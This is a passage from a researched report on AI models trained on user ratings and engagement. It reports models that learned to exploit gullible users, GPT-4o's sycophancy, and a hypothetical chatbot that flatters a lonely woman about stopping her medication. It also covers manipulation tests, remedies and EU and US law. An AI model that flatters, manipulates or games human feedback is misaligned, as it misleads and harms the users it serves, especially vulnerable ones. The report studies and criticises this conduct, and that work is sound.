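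The method is most convincing where an outcome is easy to check, such as whether a television has 8K. To judge advice about leaving a partner, a simulator would have to predict months of someone's life. The study also gave no further information to customers who bought nothing, so a customer whom the assistant had talked out of a good purchase had no reason to regret it. The booking model in the experiments by Williams and colleagues exploited a similar loophole when it learned to talk people out of travelling.

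A company could avoid the simulator by asking real users a week later whether a conversation was worth it. This would catch promises that had proved false by then, but it would work less well for false beliefs that nothing had contradicted. Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations that left them with false beliefs, and a week's delay wouldn't necessarily change that.

### Hiding who the user is

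Cleaning the training data is only a partial remedy, since neither mixing in safety data nor filtering out harmful conversations stopped Williams's models from learning to exploit gullible users. Another approach is to keep the ratings but withhold the user's traits, so that the model can't learn whom to exploit. In the earlier example with 2 per cent gullible users, the model then has to treat everyone alike, and caution gets far better ratings than encouragement.

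This protection works only if gullible users are a minority. With the same ratings, encouraging everyone scores higher than cautioning everyone once more than half of users reward encouragement. A weakness that most people share, such as a taste for mild flattery, would therefore still shape the model's replies to everyone.

Users' traits are also hard to hide. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, notes that a system can infer political views, health problems and money troubles from seemingly harmless preferences about style and content. Deleting a profile could even increase the risk if it removes an open statement of vulnerability but leaves the hints, because the larger models that Eshuijs and colleagues tested heeded open statements but exploited hints.

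Gârbacea wants developers to do the opposite and train models on individual preferences, because averages serve many people badly. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer direct answers and 40 per cent prefer answers with caveats. A reward model without information about individual raters scores direct answers log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points higher, and training pushes all answers towards directness. The gap would be the same if every rater only slightly preferred direct answers, so the model can't distinguish disagreement among raters from a weak preference they all share. The problem grows with the number of preferences. If people split 60 to 40 on length, formality and technical detail, independently, a model that follows the majority on each suits only 0.6³ = 22 per cent of them on all three.

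Some of these losses are serious. A doctor and a frightened patient need different explanations of the same diagnosis. Most raters are also English-speaking, Western and educated, so their average preferences differ from those of the people who use the model. Gârbacea reports that adapting to individuals improves results by 15 to 30 per cent on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language tasks.

The paper concedes that a model with this knowledge could also infer which arguments and emotional appeals would persuade each person, and could gradually shift people's preferences in profitable directions. It proposes "bounded personalization", in which tone, length and technical level may vary freely, while facts and safety information stay the same for everyone. Responses on sensitive subjects may also be personalized, but only with openness and user control.

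The boundary is weakest for tone, because flattery is largely a matter of tone. Shi and colleagues found that some people prefer flattery even when they notice it. Gârbacea argues that averaging also manipulates people, by making them more alike. That uses "manipulate" too broadly, since a reply that is too terse for someone neither deceives them nor exploits a weakness.

It may be safer for a model to adapt to preferences that users state than to ones it infers from their behavior. A request for short answers reveals little that a model could exploit, but a model that infers what pleases someone from thousands of reactions may also learn their weaknesses. But few people change their settings, so a system that relied on stated preferences would give most users responses suited to the average user.

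### Removing the reward for changing people

Better data doesn't remove a far-sighted system's incentive to change its users, because it can still earn better survey answers next month by changing the people who give them. Carroll and colleagues therefore changed the objective in their simulation of users whose tastes lie on a circle. At each step, their penalised recommender maximises the long-run total of

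uₜ · xₜ + ν₁ (u₀ · xₜ) + ν₂ (uₜʳ · xₜ).

Here xₜ is the item the user chooses and uₜ is the user's taste at that moment, so the first term is ordinary engagement. The other two terms measure the same item's value under the user's original taste, u₀, and under uₜʳ, the taste the user would have developed with random recommendations. The last of these stands in for how people's tastes would change without a recommender. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the penalty for departing from each baseline.

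In the two-day example with posts S and T, S scores 1.0 by both the user's current and original tastes, while T scores 1.2 by current tastes and 0.8 by the original ones. If the original taste is the only baseline, S totals 1 + ν₁ and T totals 1.2 + 0.8ν₁, so the system stops showing T once ν₁ exceeds 1. The table shows the simulation's results when all three terms had equal weight.

| Preferences used for scoring | Far-sighted, no penalty | Far-sighted, with penalty |
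|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| With random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty made the recommender much better by the users' original standards, but reduced engagement by 30 per cent, to below even the short-sighted recommender's 5.71. Engagement could fall less on a real platform, because the simulated users were designed to be easy to exploit.

The method needs several assumptions. A platform can't observe tastes, so it has to infer them from logs, which requires a formula for how tastes lead to choices. Carroll and colleagues assumed that the chance of choosing an item rises with e^(β u·x), where β sets how consistently people choose what they like. If people also click on impulse, their impulses will be counted as tastes. The logs must also come from varied enough recommenders to show how people change under a new one. When the team estimated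 tastes this way, the method still ranked the recommenders correctly, but its scores were too high. Judged by the users' original tastes, the unpenalised system scored 1.28 instead of −0.08. Finally, somebody has to decide that the baselines are acceptable. The penalty treats harmless changes, such as a new love of jazz, much like harmful ones, such as a new belief in conspiracies.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose giving the system no credit for changing people, without penalising it for change as such. They call whatever the system shouldn't use as a means the *delicate state*, Z. The system chooses the action a that maximises

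E[U(a, Z(ā))],

where U is the total reward and Z(ā) is how the delicate state would have developed if the system had taken a default action ā, such as showing a random post. The calculation includes all the effects of a except those that work through Z. If Z is the user's taste and S is the default, T gets 0.4 for today and only 0.5 for tomorrow, because the calculation assumes an unchanged taste. Its total of 0.9 is lower than the 1.0 for S.

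The paper uses an example to show how a path-specific objective differs from a penalty. An agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 points and the long path is worth 1, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path. Likewise, a feed with this kind of objective could recommend jazz to a user who had discovered it through a friend, but it would have no incentive to introduce the user to jazz to get more clicks later.

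This approach also needs strong assumptions. Designers must be able to identify which part of the world is delicate. They also need a causal model that can simulate what would have happened under the default, because experiments alone can't identify these effects over more than one step. The delicate state must also be *stable*, meaning a system with no incentive to change it is unlikely to do harm by accident.

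The last assumption did not hold in the paper's own test, which used the simulated news site from Krueger and colleagues. The new objective slowed the drift in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to training time. But it didn't stop the drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat. An earlier remedy, which moved each recommender to a different group of users at every step, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it, because it also made the recommenders more accurate.

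Farquhar and colleagues treated tastes as delicate but allowed the system to build loyalty, reasoning that a good service deserves it. That is reasonable for a news site. With a companion chatbot, though, the user's attachment may be what needs protecting, and a company that profits from attachment would have little reason to classify it as delicate.

### Testing for manipulation

A company can undo either objective at the last step by training several models and releasing the one that brings the most people back. Tests are meant to detect manipulation that training fails to prevent. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models each hold 1,000 four-turn conversations on topics such as shopping, life plans and emotional problems. GPT-4o played the user and also scored the conversations on 15 manipulative tactics, each from 0 to 10, for a maximum of 150.

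Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V3.2 averaged more than 30 points, significantly more than the other nine models. These four were also among the five most capable models with a public ranking. The fifth, GPT-5.4, scored much lower, so more capable models are not necessarily more manipulative. Flattery was among the most common tactics, and no model flatly denied facts that the user had stated.

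The scores don't measure how often these models manipulate people in ordinary use. The prompt gave each model a hidden goal, a description of the user's weaknesses, and an instruction never to mention the goal. Two of the three most common tactics involve hiding an aim, which the prompt required. The judge had instructions not to give a zero lightly, and its scores correlated at only 0.46 with those of human annotators. The simulated user had instructions to waver 30 to 60 per cent of the time when the model hit a weakness, so the test is weak evidence of the effect on real people.

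*CogManip* is more useful for comparing the same model under different instructions. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its score for fostering dependence fell by 1.41 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 1.03. When they told it to push for a particular outcome, those scores rose by 0.70 and 0.36, respectively. Neither instruction made much difference to how well the simulated user resisted GPT-5.4.

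To find out how training on user feedback changed a model, a developer would need to compare the model's behavior before and after that training, without giving it a hidden goal. The test would also need pairs of users who differ only in how easily influenced they seem, like the paired profiles that revealed the targeting in Williams's models.

### When a good A/B test isn't enough

OpenAI released its sycophantic version of GPT-4o after favourable A/B results had outweighed its testers' unease. A company that subtracts harm from benefit, and releases a model whenever

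gain in use − c × harm > 0,

where c is the weight it gives to harm, will accept any amount of harm if the gain is large enough. The alternative is a veto, under which a model has to satisfy two separate conditions:

gain in use ≥ 0 and harm ≤ a fixed limit.

A/B tests are poor at detecting harm for two reasons. They typically last only one or two weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and the YouTube and Facebook results on quality changed direction after that. They also report averages, which can hide harm to a small group. If an update makes 98 per cent of users 1 per cent more active and the other 2 per cent of users 10 per cent less active, average activity still rises by 0.78 per cent. If the update instead harms the small group by making them dependent, their activity will rise too, and the harm will appear in the results as an improvement.

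Many platforms already withhold new features from a comparison group of users for 6 to 12 months. Companies could use these groups to detect slow harm if they asked users about regret, wellbeing or beliefs as well as counting visits. But Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes typically move broad measures like wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 survey answers in each group, and many more if the harm falls on only a few people.

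A veto also works only for harms that somebody measures, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. Submitting many versions can weaken it further. If a test wrongly clears a harmful model 5 per cent of the time, a company that submits 20 harmful versions has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Retesting every version that passes, on fresh conversations, would cut this to about 5 per cent if the two tests' errors were independent.

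## What do laws and company policies allow?

Neither the European Union nor the United States forbids companies from training models on engagement or users' ratings. Their laws limit which data companies may use, how they may design a service, and how much harm the resulting system may do.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, contains two bans on manipulative systems, one concerning the technique a system uses (point (a)) and the other the people it exploits (point (b)). Both have applied since February 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, a company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines are not binding, and according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines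 on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

Suppose a chatbot has learned from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to flatter users who depend on it, though nobody at the company intended this. A lonely woman who talks to it every evening says she is thinking of stopping her prescribed medication, and the chatbot praises her courage. Point (a) applies only if the case meets all four of its conditions.

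| Condition in Article 5(1)(a) | The Commission's reading | The flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A company releases or uses an AI system | Covers the developer and any business that uses the system | Met on release |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Includes techniques that a system learned without anyone intending it | Probably met if the flattery exploits her dependence |
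| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially | People become much less able to make an informed decision, and decide differently as a result | Met if the praise is likely to make her stop the medication |
| Significant harm follows or is reasonably likely | Physical, psychological or financial harm | Met if she is likely to become seriously ill |

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a technique can be "purposefully" manipulative even if nobody intended the manipulation. The guidelines cover systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data, or because such techniques can "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback. Williams and colleagues produced this kind of feedback gaming with simulated users.

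The guidelines make an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", as long as the company has taken appropriate precautions against likely harm. Flattery is hard to call incidental if training reinforced it for earning better ratings. It is less clear which precautions are appropriate. A company could filter its training data and add safety data, as Williams and colleagues did, and still release this chatbot. But after the GPT-4o episode, it could hardly argue that the problem was unforeseeable.

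The condition about behaviour raises the same question as uplift, which is whether she would have stopped the medication without the praise. She was already considering stopping, so the chatbot may not have changed her decision. Authorities only have to prove that the system is likely to have such effects, not that it did in her case. The best evidence would be a randomised comparison with a less flattering version, which usually only the company could run.

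Authorities normally consider how a technique would affect an average member of the group it targets. If they treated all of a chatbot's users as that group, they could miss manipulation that affects only one user in fifty. The guidelines therefore allow them to consider particular individuals when manipulation is highly personalised.

The AI Act doesn't define "significant" harm. The European Commission suggests looking at how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether small effects add up. One of its examples of psychological harm is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour. A companion whose human-like design merely makes it more engaging isn't banned unless it is likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. Flattery that only takes up people's evenings would therefore probably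 be legal under the Act, as would most of the clickable advertising described earlier.

Point (b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The system must also materially distort behaviour and cause significant harm, but authorities needn't show that it impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The guidelines exclude loneliness because anyone can experience it. The woman's loneliness is therefore relevant only under point (a), but point (b) could apply if the chatbot exploited a long-term mental illness. Gullibility, which Williams's models learned to target, is not on the list either.

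The guidelines' example of economic exploitation is an algorithm that targets people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory loans. Targeting by ordinary details, such as someone's phone model or how often they travel, is generally outside point (b). This distinction will be hard to apply to models trained on logs. Kosinski and colleagues showed that many innocuous Likes can together reveal a private trait, so a model that predicts who will respond to a loan advertisement could single out people in debt without any record of their debts.

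The EU AI Act exempts research and testing before release, so it allows a company to train a manipulative model on simulated users. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, such as an A/B test on the public.

National authorities enforce these bans. Since August 2026, the Commission has also had its own powers over general-purpose models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, reports that the Commission can evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million.

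### Rules for feeds and search engines

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms and search engines. It bans *dark patterns*, which are interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. Platforms may not target advertisements by profiling people on sensitive data such as health or religion, or show minors any advertisements based on profiling. They must also explain the main factors behind their recommendations. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks their algorithms create, including risks to mental health.

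The right to a feed without profiling protects only people who choose that feed. Few people change such settings, and Gauthier and colleagues found that switching off X's algorithm did not reverse its apparent effect on political views. The duty to reduce risks could matter more because it applies to the feed that most people see.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (6 November 2026) announced a provisional finding that TikTok had breached that duty by failing to assess and limit "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's complaint that the algorithm treats watching or liking such videos as "positive signs of interest". TikTok disputes the findings, which could lead to a fine of up to 6 per cent of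 its worldwide turnover.

*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials said no EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender before. The officials chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. They analysed about 20,000 videos and the company's internal documents, and said they didn't need the exact algorithm. They concluded that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly ask for instead of signals such as viewing time.

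The main safeguard in TikTok's own risk assessment is "dispersion", which is meant to break up runs of similar videos that the app allows. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) points out that TikTok supported its lower estimate of the remaining risk partly with figures on videos it had removed for breaking its rules. Those figures don't measure whether users still see runs of similar permitted videos. A better measure would be how often such runs occur and how long they last, with and without dispersion.

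Martin describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, which found that the company had kept about 10 per cent of users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The case doesn't show that the missing safeguard caused his death. Long-term control groups are valuable for detecting slow harm, but they are much harder to justify when the company already believes that the withheld feature protects people.

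The DSA will also soon apply more strictly to ChatGPT, which the European Commission classified as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the extra duties. The lawyers Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, count 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function, but note that most use of the chatbot doesn't involve a web search. It is uncertain whether the duties extend to ordinary conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that they might, because OpenAI must also assess "related systems". If the duties do extend that far, OpenAI would have to consider how flattery affects users' mental wellbeing, and approved researchers could request data to check its assessment.

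Two proposals would go further, though neither is law yet. The KIDS Act, which the Commission introduced in September 2026, would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. The Digital Fairness Act followed on 11 November. It would turn the EU's existing directive on unfair commercial practices into a directly applicable regulation and add nearly twenty obligations, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Isola expects these to include controls for turning off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes much of the proposal but objects that it leaves too much of the work to users. Few users use the settings they already have, which supports this objection.

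### Reusing logs for training

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for each purpose for which it uses personal data. A chatbot company that keeps conversations to answer its users therefore can't assume that it may also train on them. It can ask for consent, or argue that it has a *legitimate interest* in training. To rely on legitimate interest, it must need the data for training, and users' rights must not outweigh its interest. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interest can justify developing AI models, depending on the case. Users can object, and stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health details, which people often mention to chatbots.

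The law is stricter about some advertising. The European Commission cites a 2023 judgment against Meta, in which the Court of Justice held that a large social network needs consent to personalise advertisements with data about what people do elsewhere online. A separate regulation allows targeted political advertising online only if it uses data that the person provided and the person has explicitly consented. Targeting voters with Facebook data gathered the way Cambridge Analytica gathered it would break that rule.

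Regulators have applied the GDPR to a companion chatbot. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that Italy fined the company behind Replika €5 million, partly over inadequate age checks. But data-protection law mainly governs whether a company may use a rating, not what a model learns from it. For example, a user can validly consent to training that makes the chatbot more flattering.

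### The United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is *deceptive* if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is *unfair* if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

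A company that promised not to train on conversations and then did so would be an easy case of deception. A flattering chatbot is a harder case, because users can't easily avoid harm they don't notice, but the company could point to the people the chatbot helps. The AI Act's bans don't generally weigh harm to one group against benefit to another.

The FTC can also seek the deletion of models. In 2021 it reached a settlement that required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent.

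In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to provide information about those chatbots. It asked how the companies make money from user engagement, how they test for harm, especially to children, and how they use or share personal information from conversations. The orders are not findings that anyone broke the law. The complaint in the title of Mills's article is a separate 67-page document that others submitted to the agency.

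States have passed more specific laws on companion chatbots. Mills lists statutes in California, New York and Connecticut, and notes that California's SB 243 lets people sue without waiting for a regulator. SB 243 requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users they know are minors, every three hours, to take a break. An early draft would also have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage engagement, but legislators removed that provision, and the final law does not restrict training chatbots for engagement.

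### What chatbot companies promise

Within these limits, companies write their own rules on training. OpenAI's published policy in 2025 was to train on consumers' conversations unless they opted out, and not to train on business customers' data by default. Google offered a similar opt-out for its Gemini chatbot. Anthropic had not normally trained on consumers' chats, but in August 2025 it began asking users to choose, with training switched on by default. It said it would keep conversations for up to five years if users agreed, compared with 30 days for other users.

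Opting out of training did not necessarily exclude rated conversations. Under OpenAI's policy, if someone who had opted out gave a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company could still train on the whole conversation. Anthropic also reserved the right to train on conversations that users submitted as feedback. This exception matters because rated conversations are the most useful for training on user feedback.

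The companies differ more on advertising. In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its chatbot to personalise posts and advertisements in most countries, though not in the EU or Britain. It said it would not use discussions of subjects such as health, religion or politics to choose advertisements. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. It promised that they would not influence the chatbot's answers and that it would not sell users' data to advertisers. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that OpenAI has since announced an expansion of these advertisements across Europe, where the DSA will require a public archive of them.

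A promise not to sell conversations protects privacy, but the company can still learn from its own records which advertisements work after which conversations. Those records would combine what people confide with what they click on, which is more than a shop or a social feed usually has.

### Should developers track persuasion as a severe risk?

Some developers also commit to testing new models for especially dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* originally included persuasion, but the company removed it in April 2025 because it judged that persuasion did not meet the revised framework's criteria. Under that version, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through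 rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm would be likely to result. The company described the change as putting its earlier research on manipulation into practice.

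Both companies reserve these frameworks for very large harms, so they disagree mainly about whether persuasion could cause one. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give some support to both positions. AI persuaded people better than expert humans did, but most of the effect faded within months. Google DeepMind's choice still seems better, because a company can track an ability that isn't yet dangerous, and early tests can show how fast it is growing.

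Neither framework would do much in the case of the woman and her medication. A chatbot can influence her without being able to sway a population, and the harm to her would be far below either company's threshold. Tests of a model's capacity for misuse would also not detect flattery that it learned from ratings and uses unprompted.
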